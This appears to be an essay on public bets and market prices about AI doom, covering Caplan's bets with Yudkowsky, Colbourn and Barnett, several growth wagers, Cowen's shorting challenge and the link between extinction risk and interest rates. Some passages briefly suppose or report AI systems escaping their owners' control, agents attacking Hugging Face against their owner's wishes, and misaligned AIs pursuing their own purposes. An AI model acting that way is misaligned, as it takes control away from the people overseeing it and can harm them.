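For the bet with Yudkowsky, *R* is 2 and *T* is 13. If *r* is zero, the break-even probability is 50 percent. At 2 percent interest, $1 grows to about $1.29, so the break-even probability is about 35 percent. At 5.5 percent, $1 grows to about $2, and the break-even probability is about zero because the pessimist could invest Caplan's $100 and repay him from the proceeds.

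This is why Caplan called the agreement "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%." He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's scenario. In an essay on AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report that the real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. At that rate, the break-even probability would be about 39 percent. Real rates never exceeded 5 percent in their data.

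Caplan's acceptance of the bet is even weaker evidence of his beliefs than his remark suggests. Suppose he was going to save the $100 anyway. If the world ends, he loses it whether he lent it to Yudkowsky or put it in a bank. If the world survives, he gets $200 instead of about $129 from an investment at 2 percent. So he does better by betting even if he thinks doom is likely, as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay.

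The same comparison makes the bet a bad deal for a pessimist with savings. Taking $100 out of savings that earn 2 percent costs about $129 in 2030 if the world survives, whereas taking $100 from Caplan costs $200. Both cost nothing if the world ends. A pessimist who wants to spend more before the end should therefore use up savings first, then take out any loan with an interest rate below 5.5 percent, and only then take Caplan's bet. The formula only compares the bet with doing nothing, and a pessimist often has better options, so refusing the bet is weak evidence of insincerity.

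### Two bets with Greg Colbourn

Caplan says nobody else tried to make the same bet with him for nine years, until Greg Colbourn accepted. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and that Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same deadline in 2030. Caplan spells the name "Colburn," but an earlier bet is signed Gregory Hamish Colbourn.

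That earlier bet was much larger. In 2024, Vasco Grilo, who donates to animal charities and doubts that AI will cause extinction, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization of his choice in January 2028. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all* (2024).

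Here are the break-even probabilities for all three bets, assuming that the second one with Caplan runs for three and a half years:

| Real interest rate | Yudkowsky and Caplan, 13 years | Colbourn and Caplan, about 3.5 years | Colbourn and Grilo, 3.67 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 percent | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5.5 percent | about 0% | 40% | 39% |
| Yearly interest the pessimist pays if the world survives | 5.5% | 22% | 21% |

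Interest rates hardly matter in the shorter bets, so these bets test beliefs about doom better than Yudkowsky's does. They are also much worse deals for the pessimist. Caplan argues that pessimists should consider them better deals, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected and his defeat is more foreseeable in 2026 than it was in 2017. Whether he is right depends on how much the chance of doom by 2030 has risen. Someone who put that chance at 40 percent in 2017 would have gained from the first bet at 2 percent interest, but would lose on the new one unless their estimate had risen above 46 percent.

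Grilo would otherwise have put the €10,000 in a global stock fund, where he assumed it would grow to about €12,000 at a real return of 5 percent a year. To break even, he needed to receive at least 60 percent of the repayment, and he expected to receive 90 percent.

Colbourn had told him that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that, if it came, the chance of doom was about 90 percent. According to Grilo, Colbourn thought extinction by the deadline was slightly less likely than not. The bet was therefore roughly fair by Colbourn's own estimate, counting only the money.

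### Whether the pessimist will pay

The optimist can also lose because the pessimist doesn't pay. A pessimist who sincerely expects doom has good reason to spend the money, and could have none left if the world survives. Suppose Yudkowsky had a 20 percent chance of failing to repay for reasons other than doom. At 2 percent interest, his break-even probability of doom would drop from 35 percent to 19 percent, because he would expect to repay less. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post thought the most relevant question about the bet was whether both men, or their estates, would remember to settle it.

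On Econlib, Garett Jones suggested that if a pessimist received $1 today, repaying $2 after twelve years would be plenty with collateral, and perhaps $4 without it. If these sums are adjusted for inflation and interest is 2 percent, the pessimist breaks even at a 37 percent probability of doom with collateral and 68 percent without. An honest pessimist who has no collateral must therefore consider doom much more likely before the bet is worth taking.

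But cash collateral defeats the purpose of the bet, which is to give the person who expects doom more money to spend before the end. To be sure of having $200 in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017 at 2 percent interest. He would have received only $100, leaving him $55 less to spend. The money he set aside would be useless if the world ended and would otherwise go to Caplan. A commenter under Grilo's post made a similar point to Colbourn, telling him he would do better to donate his own money to PauseAI.

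The bet makes more sense for a pessimist who can repay from future earnings or from property that is hard to sell. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and was willing to sell a rental house to pay, or to pledge it as security, but someone had told him that a court probably would not enforce such a contract. He also considered leaving money with a third party or using automated cryptocurrency contracts, but both would have tied up more of his money, so he preferred to rely on his public reputation. A lack of optimists was not the main obstacle, since several commenters said they would bet thousands of dollars against him and one offered as much as six figures.

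Grilo dealt with trust partly by choosing a bettor with altruistic motives. He knew Colbourn cared about preventing extinction, and the money went to an organization rather than to personal spending. Another commenter thought such motives made default more likely. If Colbourn believed the world was almost certainly doomed and a little extra money might save it, he ought to spend everything and worry about his debts later. Colbourn said this attitude was part of the reason AI is dangerous, since people are destroying what everyone shares for short-term gain.

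### What money and reputation do to the odds

The formula assumes that a dollar today is worth as much to the pessimist as (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars at the deadline. Many people would value it differently. For someone to whom a dollar today is worth *w* dollars at the deadline, the break-even probability becomes 1 − *w*/*R*.

For someone who already has most of what money can buy, a few extra years of spending may bring little pleasure. If *w* is 0.8 and *R* is 2, the break-even probability is 60 percent. For Colbourn, *w* was much higher. He wrote that a sum given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than twice that sum in 2028. With *w* above 2, the bet is worth taking at any probability of doom, including zero. He valued an early donation so highly because he thought the danger was urgent, so his acceptance is evidence of that belief, but we can't infer from it whether he put the chance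 of doom at 20 percent or 80 percent.

Colbourn also wanted the bet to attract attention, and said his main motivation was signaling. He had hoped to bet against someone who wanted AI to advance faster and dismissed the danger, since a bet against a fellow member of the effective altruism community would attract less notice. One commenter said such a bet is a worse signal of belief, because a bettor may accept a financial loss in exchange for publicity. Another argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that he could not get bank loans and could only borrow against cryptocurrency, at around 10 percent a year, a rate that might rise above 15. That was still cheaper than the 21 percent implied by his bet with Grilo, which suggests that he paid extra for the attention.

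Reputation also works against pessimists who bet. If humanity survives to 2030, Caplan will have won publicly and his opponents will be embarrassed, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to give him credit. A person who gives doom a 40 percent chance may reasonably avoid a bet that can damage their credibility but never improve it. The people who accept anyway are more likely to be activists looking for publicity, so their odds are a poor guide to what other worried people think.

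The small stakes make these problems worse. If interest rates stay at 2 percent, Caplan's gain over an ordinary investment will be about $71 in 2030, which is too little to outweigh the fun of the bet for either man. One reader of his original post commented that trivial sums are a poor way to signal sincere beliefs about the most important issues. Five people have bet a total of $300,000 on whether the US economy will grow explosively by the end of 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), but the winners of that bet can expect to be alive to collect.

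### Whether a sincere pessimist would borrow

Caplan uses these bets to argue that anyone who took AI doom seriously would "obviously" borrow heavily to enjoy the final years. He writes that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be doing so. Lenders already offer a loan with the same cash flows as his bet, the balloon loan, which the borrower repays in one lump at the end. A balloon mortgage also lets the pessimist live in the house. A reader of Garett Jones's post found it odd that survivalists are not deep in debt, and wondered if they were hedging their bets.

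Whether borrowing makes sense depends on the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that someone earns the same amount in the ten years before a possible doomsday as in the ten years after it, and that doubling their spending always adds the same amount of well-being. Let *k* be the amount to repay for each dollar borrowed. The loan that gives the most well-being on average, as a share of ten years' income, is

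*b* = (1 − *k*(1 − *p*)) / (*k*(2 − *p*)).

If the result is negative, the person should save instead of borrowing. In the table, the borrower repays $1.50 for each dollar borrowed, or about 4 percent interest a year over ten years.

| Chance of doom within ten years | Best loan without interest | Best loan with interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | half a year's income | none |
| 50 percent | 3.3 years' income | 1.1 years' income |
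| 90 percent | 8.2 years' income | 5.2 years' income |

Caplan is right about people who say that doom is nearly certain and close. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a computer science professor who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99 percent. The professor avoided the question when the psychologist Paul Bloom asked whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education. If he was saving normally, he either did not believe his estimate or was not acting on it.

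The argument has little force against most people who worry about AI. The median researcher in Grace's survey put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, and a person with that estimate should not borrow at ordinary interest rates. Yglesias complains in Slow Boring that optimists call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder why these people don't act as if the world were doomed. A 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a great deal of public spending on safety, even though it is too small to justify remortgaging a house.

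Even people with high estimates of the risk have reasons to be cautious about betting on it. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that someone who spends everything by 2030 will have two miserable years before dying if the disaster arrives in 2032. Banks also limit how much people can borrow, as Colbourn found.

People also tend to live as those around them do. A worried person who empties a pension fund may lose the trust of friends, employers and the officials they hope to persuade. According to the essay, even a fatal diagnosis only moderately changes how people invest, how much they donate and how fast they spend their savings, apart from medical costs. People don't usually conclude from this that the patients disbelieve their doctors. The comparison weakens Caplan's inference considerably, though a dying person may want to leave money to heirs, which someone who expects extinction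 cannot do.

A reader of the essay gave another reason. If there is a 95 percent chance that the universe disappears overnight, the reader argued, you should plan for the 5 percent chance that it doesn't, when you will want your retirement savings. This is sound advice for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future, since that person gains little from spending more on themselves, but it is mistaken for someone who mostly wants to enjoy the years that remain, because a 95 percent chance of having no future is a strong reason to spend more now.

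People who care about the long future can also act on their beliefs by devoting their time and money to preventing the disaster. According to the LessWrong essay, many prominent pessimists do this, though the ones who don't are less visible. Giving up a career is a bigger stake than $100, although a job in AI safety also brings salary and status.

### Betting on events before the end

The LessWrong essay recommends betting on intermediate events instead, since a person who gets many smaller predictions right will be more convincing about the large one. Either side can then collect if it wins, and the odds imply a probability. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, for example, one party pays $5,000 if the AI market does not crash by the end of 2026 and the other pays $25,000 if it does. The break-even probability of a crash is 5,000 divided by 30,000, or about 17 percent, with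 little need to adjust for interest rates or for how much money would be worth shortly before the end of the world. But a crash would be weak evidence about doom, because it could either make powerful AI less likely or only delay it.

A more useful bet would concern an event that pessimists expect and optimists don't. Suppose the pessimists' account gives a 70 percent chance that an AI will escape its owners' control and do serious harm by 2030, while the optimists' account gives 20 percent. A neutral person who starts with even odds between the two accounts should put the probability of the pessimists' account at 78 percent after such an event, and at 27 percent if 2030 passes without one. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* suggests staking reputation and time as well, by making a public prediction and gaining standing if it comes true. A stake of this kind avoids the problem of repayment.

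Some people have tried to bet specifically on whether a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the world. In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, a reader claimed to have paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a misaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Unlike in an ordinary doom bet, Yudkowsky can be wrong about when such an AI will be built without losing, and he owes nothing if it never arrives. Ignoring interest, the reader gains on average if the chance of a misaligned superintelligence that leaves the world intact is above 1 percent. But the bet may stay open for a very long time, and the two could disagree about when it had settled, because an AI that had not yet destroyed the world might still do so later.

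Bets on intermediate events need similar care. Hanson already expects some AIs to disobey or steal, so he could lose a bet against an AI escaping control and still expect its owners, customers and the courts to contain the damage. He and the pessimists would have to bet instead on what happens after the escape, such as whether the owner shuts the system down within a month or whether other companies' AIs join it.

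## Public bets on AI abilities and economic growth

Caplan has also bet on events that both sides expect to live through, such as exam grades and economic growth. The odds of these bets show more clearly what the bettors believe.

### What a winning record proves

Caplan thinks people are more careful about their opinions when they have to bet on them, because talk alone risks nothing. A bettor has to name an event, a deadline and the odds, and loses money and reputation if wrong. In his "Bettor's Oath," which Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) reprints, he promises to bet on his words, refine them or take them back, and never to protest after losing that he was "really right." By then he had made more than 20 public bets without losing one. On Econlib he argues that one win could be luck, but that someone who wins ten out of ten almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment.

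Luck is a poor explanation for Caplan's record. If every bet were a coin toss, he would have about a one in a million chance of winning 20 in a row. But if his side of each bet had a 95 percent chance of winning, he would win 20 in a row 36 percent of the time. A commenter on Econlib (2017) suspected something like this and suggested adding up the money won instead of counting wins. Yudkowsky answered that Caplan's wins meant "something important." They do, since Caplan must have judged those questions better than his opponents, but it doesn't follow that he will judge well on a subject he knows less about, such as AI.

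Counting wins also ignores the odds. When Cowen lost a bet with Caplan about unemployment, he complained that such bets end up being about the bettors' relative status. A commenter on a post by Caplan (2016) noted that Cowen had claimed only a better than 9 percent chance of being right. Someone in that position expects to lose about nine times in ten.

The exact wording of a bet can also decide who wins. Britain left the European Union on January 31, 2020. Caplan's *Steyn on Our EU Bet* quotes the columnist Mark Steyn's admission that Caplan had won because Britain was still a member on January 1.

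### The exam bet

Caplan first tested AI on his labor economics midterm from the fall of 2022. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan predicted a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without showing much comprehension. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D on Caplan's scale, where a D starts at 25 and an A at 60. It got no points on a question that asked whether mechanics' wages would rise if the government licensed them without improving their work.

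Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thought the D was astonishing. Ten years earlier, he pointed out, no program could reliably write a coherent answer to such a question, let alone a correct one. He offered Caplan a bet, and they agreed on these terms in January 2023:

- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which gets one attempt at each.
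- Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A- on at least five of the six.
- Each side risks $500, and Barnett paid his share at the start.
- If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an earlier one.

The break-even probability is 50 percent, or slightly more for Barnett because he gave up the use of his money for six years. Caplan relied on his 95 percent base rate for technologies being oversold, which would leave AI about a 5 percent chance of being an exception.

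The forecast failed within about three months. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 73 on the same midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. It still missed the question about mechanics, but its score for explaining an argument by the economist Paul Krugman rose from 2 to 10 out of 10. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave GPT-4 the exam separately, tried to grade as strictly as Caplan does, and arrived at 66.

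Caplan admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He suspected at first that GPT-4 had seen his blog post about the exam during training, though friends assured him it had not. So Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, tested it on an exam from a course he had never taught. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, and Caplan called it "the real deal."

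Someone who starts from Caplan's 5 percent should change their mind a great deal after such a result. Suppose, for illustration, that an oversold technology has a 2 percent chance of going from a D to an A in three months, and a truly important one has a 40 percent chance. The probability that AI is an exception then rises from 5 percent to about 51 percent. The base rate was therefore a defensible place to start. Caplan's mistake was to expect that AI would improve slowly if it improved at all, which the 95 percent figure gave him no reason to believe.

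The grades are an uncertain measure of AI's abilities. Several readers of Caplan's post about the second exam complained that the exam rewarded students for repeating his opinions. One reader could not get Microsoft's Bing Chat, which reportedly ran on GPT-4, to solve the first question consistently. Caplan values his exams because he has written them for 25 years and knows how much thought a good answer takes. He told Rob Wiblin, the host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that he had considered AI "total vaporware" until about a year earlier, and that the results had proved Barnett right.

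He has not conceded the bet, however. After GPT-4 earned its first A, he gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck and noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he might owe. A few months earlier, he had expected nearly the reverse odds. If the AI had an independent 50 percent chance of an A on each exam, it would earn at least five A's out of six only 11 percent of the time. For Barnett to have an 85 to 90 percent chance of winning, the AI needs roughly a 90 percent chance on each exam.

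A prediction market put Caplan's chance of winning at 7 percent in early 2025, according to a copy of the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. AI has improved a lot since then, so his chance is probably lower now, but the bet stays open until January 2029 unless he concedes.

### Barnett's own losing bet

Barnett had also underestimated AI. He and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, had offered even odds that at most one of a list of milestones would occur by January 1, 2026. The milestones in *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* include a score above 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test; a score above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems; and a training run on computers worth $1 billion.

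Barnett conceded in 2023, nearly three years before the deadline, and both men paid. He said that he had expected advanced AI to arrive too late, and that he hadn't noticed he would lose if past trends merely continued. The bet was also easy to lose because any two milestones on the list were enough. Barnett studied these trends for a living and still bet on slower progress than occurred, so the exam bet was not necessarily a contest between a good forecaster and a bad one.

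### Three bets on growth

Barnett and Caplan bet again in July 2023, on the world economy. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later made a broader bet with Caplan. In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on growth in the United States. The bettor or group listed first in each row of the table expects AI to have large effects.

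| Bettors | The first side wins if | First side risks | Second side risks | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett against Caplan | World output rises 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in a single year before 2043 | $500 in stocks | $2,000 in stocks | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% |
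| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person rises 15 percent above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |

The break-even probability is the first side's stake divided by the total.

Barnett's argument for fast growth is that companies can copy software much faster than people can raise children, so the number of AI workers could grow very quickly and those workers could improve AI further. Caplan replies in *Explosive Growth Bet* that hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, would get in the way. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when builders wait a decade for permits. But the bet requires growth of only 30 percent. Caplan may have read "130 percent of the previous peak" as growth of 130 percent, in which case he gave Barnett better odds than he meant to.

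A reader objected that countries with strict rules could lose out to countries without them. The effect would take a while to show up in world output. If a permissive country produced a fifth of world output and everyone else grew at 3 percent, that country would have to grow by about 138 percent in a year for world growth to reach 30 percent.

Karnofsky could win his bet with slower growth. Output would quadruple in 20 years if it grew about 7.2 percent a year. If it grew 3 percent a year for the first ten years, it would have to grow about 11.5 percent a year for the next ten. Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period. He is not sure whether the change will be good or bad, which is why Caplan calls this the "feast-or-famine" bet. A reader of Caplan's post put Karnofsky's chance at about 10 percent and attributed much of that to war, which might be unrelated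 to AI. Caplan judges the outcome, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output crossed either line.

Moll and Ho's bet has the largest stakes and the most precise terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At the usual 2 percent a year, output per person takes about seven years to rise by 15 percent. The bettors measure the rise from the previous peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count, and they include only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AIs. Nobody has put money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay. Most forecasters would expect Moll and Ho to win. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon, who is optimistic about growth, expects 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

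Money is worth less to people once they are rich, which affects what these odds imply. Caplan and Barnett bet in stocks because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right. Stock prices would probably rise along with incomes, so 20 percent is a fair reading of their odds. The amounts in Moll and Ho's bet adjust only for inflation. If explosive growth made the fast-growth side rich enough that each $4 they won was worth only $3 to them, their break-even probability would be 25 percent. Moll and Ho could also accept the bet while giving explosive growth up to a 25 percent chance, since money would matter less to them when they had to pay.

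### DeBoer's offer to Alexander

The essayist Freddie deBoer is a harsher skeptic than any of the economists. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), he offered to bet Alexander that the economy would stay basically normal for the next three years. He wrote that he would take claims about AI seriously only when people could show him its present effects, and that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. This assumption is close to Caplan's base rate and would also miss the rare exception.

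DeBoer chose economic measures such as unemployment, wages and inequality because they are harder to dispute afterwards than what counts as artificial general intelligence. But he would win only if all his conditions held through February 14, 2029. One was that no occupational category in the official statistics would lose half its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, considered this rash because some tiny category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. If there were ten independent conditions and each had a 95 percent chance of holding, deBoer would have about a 60 percent chance of winning.

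Kling gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning. He also thought that many or all of the benchmarks would be breached if the bet ran for six or eight years, so he would not take a deBoer win in 2029 as support for skepticism.

Some people had told deBoer that his limit of 18 percent unemployment was too high to be a real test. He replied in the comments that it was hard to set limits that only AI could breach, and pointed out that unemployment had reached about 15 percent in the pandemic.

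### What the lost bets imply for other forecasts

AI can earn A's without changing the economy much, and economic change doesn't necessarily put anyone in danger. Caplan was wrong about AI's abilities, but the growth bets are unresolved. Only his prepaid bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn concern danger.

Caplan's mistake about AI abilities should still lower confidence in his other forecasts to the extent that they come from the same rule. He applied the rule that new technologies disappoint to the exam, and he predicted slow growth partly because of a maxim from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. That maxim would have led him to dismiss GPT-4 too. The exam results do not weaken his separate argument about permits and other bottlenecks. One reader of his original announcement had already warned that success on exams might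 be a poor guide to usefulness at work, and would have preferred a bet on something with clear economic value, such as writing advertisements.

Hanson now makes a similar argument in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a November 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that AI has become impressive at mathematics and coding but doubts that this will carry over to most other jobs. He argues that a country could not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling the world its advice, because there is not enough demand for it. He mentions a METR report that Anthropic's rate of improvement on key measures had recently doubled, but suggests that this could be a one-time jump.

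Hanson also argues that if AI had made programmers much more productive, their total pay should have risen noticeably, and it hasn't. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because total pay rises if cheaper software leads customers to buy much more of it but can fall if AI replaces programmers. Hanson's point about mathematics is stronger, but it is a new argument for a view he already held, since he did not base his earlier lack of alarm on a distinction between coding and other work.

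Caplan changed his mind about AI's abilities but hardly changed his view of the danger. He told Wiblin that it would not shock him if AI could do the mental work of 10 billion people by 2060, and that he would not worry as long as people had programmed it to do what they want. He gave less than a 1 percent chance that machines would by then have goals of their own that nobody could reset, because people do not want to build such machines. He also thought AI might double the risk of an engineered virus, but he considered the existing risk low and expected the shortage of laboratories and materials to keep it low. His reasons for not worrying are now continued human control and physical obstacles, neither of which follows from AI getting low exam grades.

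Caplan said he would worry considerably more about machines that nobody could switch off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their owner had not wanted, which is some evidence against his confidence that people get the machines they want, though he was asking about a permanent loss of control. One of his readers asked whether he would worry that safety research was five years behind if AI abilities had arrived five years earlier than he expected. In his 2026 post on the bet with Colbourn, Caplan does not answer and says only that he still scoffs at the prospect of extinction.

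### Why growth bets reveal little about doom

Yglesias points out that people who fear AI and people who are very optimistic about it both expect it to be extremely powerful. A bet on growth can distinguish both groups' views from Caplan's and Moll's, but not from each other.

Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be an ordinary technology, 25 percent that it will be powerful and safe, and 15 percent that it will be powerful and dangerous. Suppose also that ordinary AI never produces a year of 15 percent economic growth by 2033, while powerful AI, safe or dangerous, has a 40 percent chance of doing so before any disaster. If that growth occurs, the chance that AI is dangerous rises to 37.5 percent, but only because ordinary AI has been ruled out. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 11 percent. In both cases, if AI is powerful, the odds that it is safe rather than dangerous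 remain five to three.

So if Moll and Ho win, people who worry about AI should worry only a little less, mainly because powerful AI will have turned out to be further away. Someone could still use AI to design a virus that kills millions before AI has raised output at all. None of the growth bets could pay anyone after human extinction, and the bets with Caplan would lapse if either bettor died.

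Karnofsky's bet could pay out even while people were losing control of AI. Caplan has agreed to count goods that official statistics might miss, and Karnofsky's example was misaligned AIs producing enormous quantities of things for their own purposes. MacAskill, who is betting on explosive growth, has arranged for his winnings to go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

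## What share prices and interest rates say about AI doom

The bets between economists involve at most a few hundred thousand dollars, while investors stake trillions on the future, some of it in contracts that run for thirty years. If investors expected AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, they would presumably trade differently, and prices would change. Cowen and three other economists have therefore used market prices to test the worriers' claims.

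### Cowen's question

Cowen asks people who expect doom why they don't short the market. Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return it, which makes money if the price has fallen. A November 2024 essay, later reposted in Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), contrasted his challenge with the opposite advice, to buy AI shares. Cowen raised the question again in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026).

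Cowen's reasoning draws on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what traders know, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading until the price moves. On this view, people who worry about AI doom should be able to make money if they know something other investors don't, and otherwise should ask why those investors are so calm. Some worriers answer that markets are bad at pricing distant and unusual risks. Cowen replies that protection against those risks must then be cheap, so they should buy it.

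Cowen recommends that people who fear AI doom buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. An "out-of-the-money" put sets that price well below today's, so it costs little and pays only after a large fall. They could keep the rest of their savings in shares, spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts, and treat that money as an insurance premium if they turn out to be wrong. Cowen gives them no credit for owning AI shares, since shares earn a normal return even for people whose theories are wrong.

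The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks this misses the point. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so betting on a fall in share prices would probably lose money. He also sees some chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless. The table gives illustrative gains and losses over one year for someone who shorts a share index that stands at 100, or who pays 1 for a put that lets them sell at 70.

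| What happens during the year | Index at the end | Short sale | Put |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 150 | lose 50 | lose 1 |
| Ordinary year | 107 | lose 7 | lose 1 |
| AI disaster that most people survive | 40 | gain 60 | gain 29 |
| People gradually lose control while company profits soar | 130 | lose 30 | lose 1 |
| Sudden extinction | no market | nobody to collect | nobody to collect |

Both positions pay only in the third case. Cowen's best argument is that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios pass through such a stage, so someone worried about doom could profit well before the end. He has some evidence that investors react early. In February 2026, share prices reportedly fell in response to a viral essay imagining mass white-collar unemployment.

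What a put is worth to someone worried about AI depends on the probability of a crash. The put in the table returns 30 for each 1 paid if the index falls to 40, so it breaks even if the chance of that is about 3.3 percent a year. Suppose ordinary causes alone make such a crash that likely, so the price is fair if AI poses no danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent over ten years, and thinks a crash would come first half the time, should add about half a percentage point a year to that probability, which makes the put worth about 1.15. The buyer then gains 15 percent on average but loses the whole stake in 96 years out of 100, and option sellers usually charge more than the average payout. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent over ten years should value the same put at about twice its price.

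So Cowen's question is fair to ask people who think doom is likely and close, but the answers are much less informative when they come from people with estimates like the median AI researcher's 5 to 10 percent. The question also tests whether people believe in a disaster that leaves markets open, which isn't quite what the dispute is about.

Many worriers have bet that AI will push share prices up rather than down. Yglesias writes that the investment advice he has received from them has been mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it has paid off well. Some recommend out-of-the-money calls, which pay off if the market rises sharply. Yglesias concludes that, for an investor, the opposite of the worriers' view is that AI is a bubble. A rise in Nvidia's price is no evidence of danger, as Cowen says, but these investors did act on the part of their forecast that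 they could profit from.

### What high share prices can mean

American shares are expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the CAPE, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, reached 40.3. It had passed 40 only once before in 145 years of records, between January 1999 and September 2000, during the dot-com boom. After that boom, the S&P 500 took until February 2013 to regain its old level.

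The same episode shows why betting against the market is hard even for people who are right. Anyone who shorted the index when the CAPE first passed 40 saw the index rise by roughly another fifth before it peaked in March 2000. Puts limit the loss, but the owner must keep replacing them as they expire. Someone who followed Cowen's advice and spent $10,000 a year on puts would spend $150,000 if the crash took fifteen years.

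A large boom can offset a large risk, so high share prices are not evidence that investors rule out doom. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and expects AI doom, made this argument against Cowen in October 2026. He said that a "doomer DCF" gives the S&P 500's actual price, about 20 times the next year's earnings. A discounted cash flow (DCF) adds up a company's future profits and counts later ones for less.

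For a company that pays out all its profits, the calculation comes down to

price ÷ earnings = 1/(*k* + δ − *g*),

where *k* is the yearly return investors require, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the growth of profits while people survive. If investors require 7 percent, see no risk of extinction and expect growth of 2 percent, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If they put the risk of extinction at 10 percent a year and expect growth of 12 percent, it is again 20. The price depends on the difference between growth and danger, so it can't separate an ordinary future from a spectacular and very dangerous one.

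Shapira also thinks some AI companies are undervalued. In another conversation that month, Shapira said Google was easily worth $10 trillion, when its market value was about $3.4 trillion. Someone can hold that view and still expect AI to kill everyone, since a company may earn a great deal before that happens.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that faster growth could lower share prices. People who expect to be much richer demand a higher return before they will save, which reduces the present value of future profits. The net effect on share prices depends on how much higher a return they demand. The three economists therefore prefer to look at interest rates, which should rise whether people expect riches or extinction.

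### How extinction risk would raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a person's decision to save a dollar, giving up what it would buy today. A year later the person has 1 + *r* dollars, where *r* is the real interest rate, but can spend them only if still alive, which has probability 1 − δ. The person is also impatient, and divides next year's well-being by 1 + ρ when weighing it against this year's. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the value of an extra dollar also falls by a factor of (1 + *g*)^γ, where γ, as in Jones's model, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

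People save until the last dollar saved is worth as much to them as the last dollar spent:

1 = (1 + *r*) × (1 − δ) / ((1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)^γ).

When the rates are small, this is approximately

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*.

With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and γ equal to 1, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone came to believe that humanity faced a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, lenders would want 8 percent. Explosive growth would raise the rate even more. Chow and colleagues take 30 percent growth a year as their benchmark, which gives an interest rate of 31 percent with the same impatience and γ. They note that economists' estimates of γ run from about 0.5 to 5, so the rate could be as low as 16 percent or far above 31. All of these higher rates are far outside recent experience.

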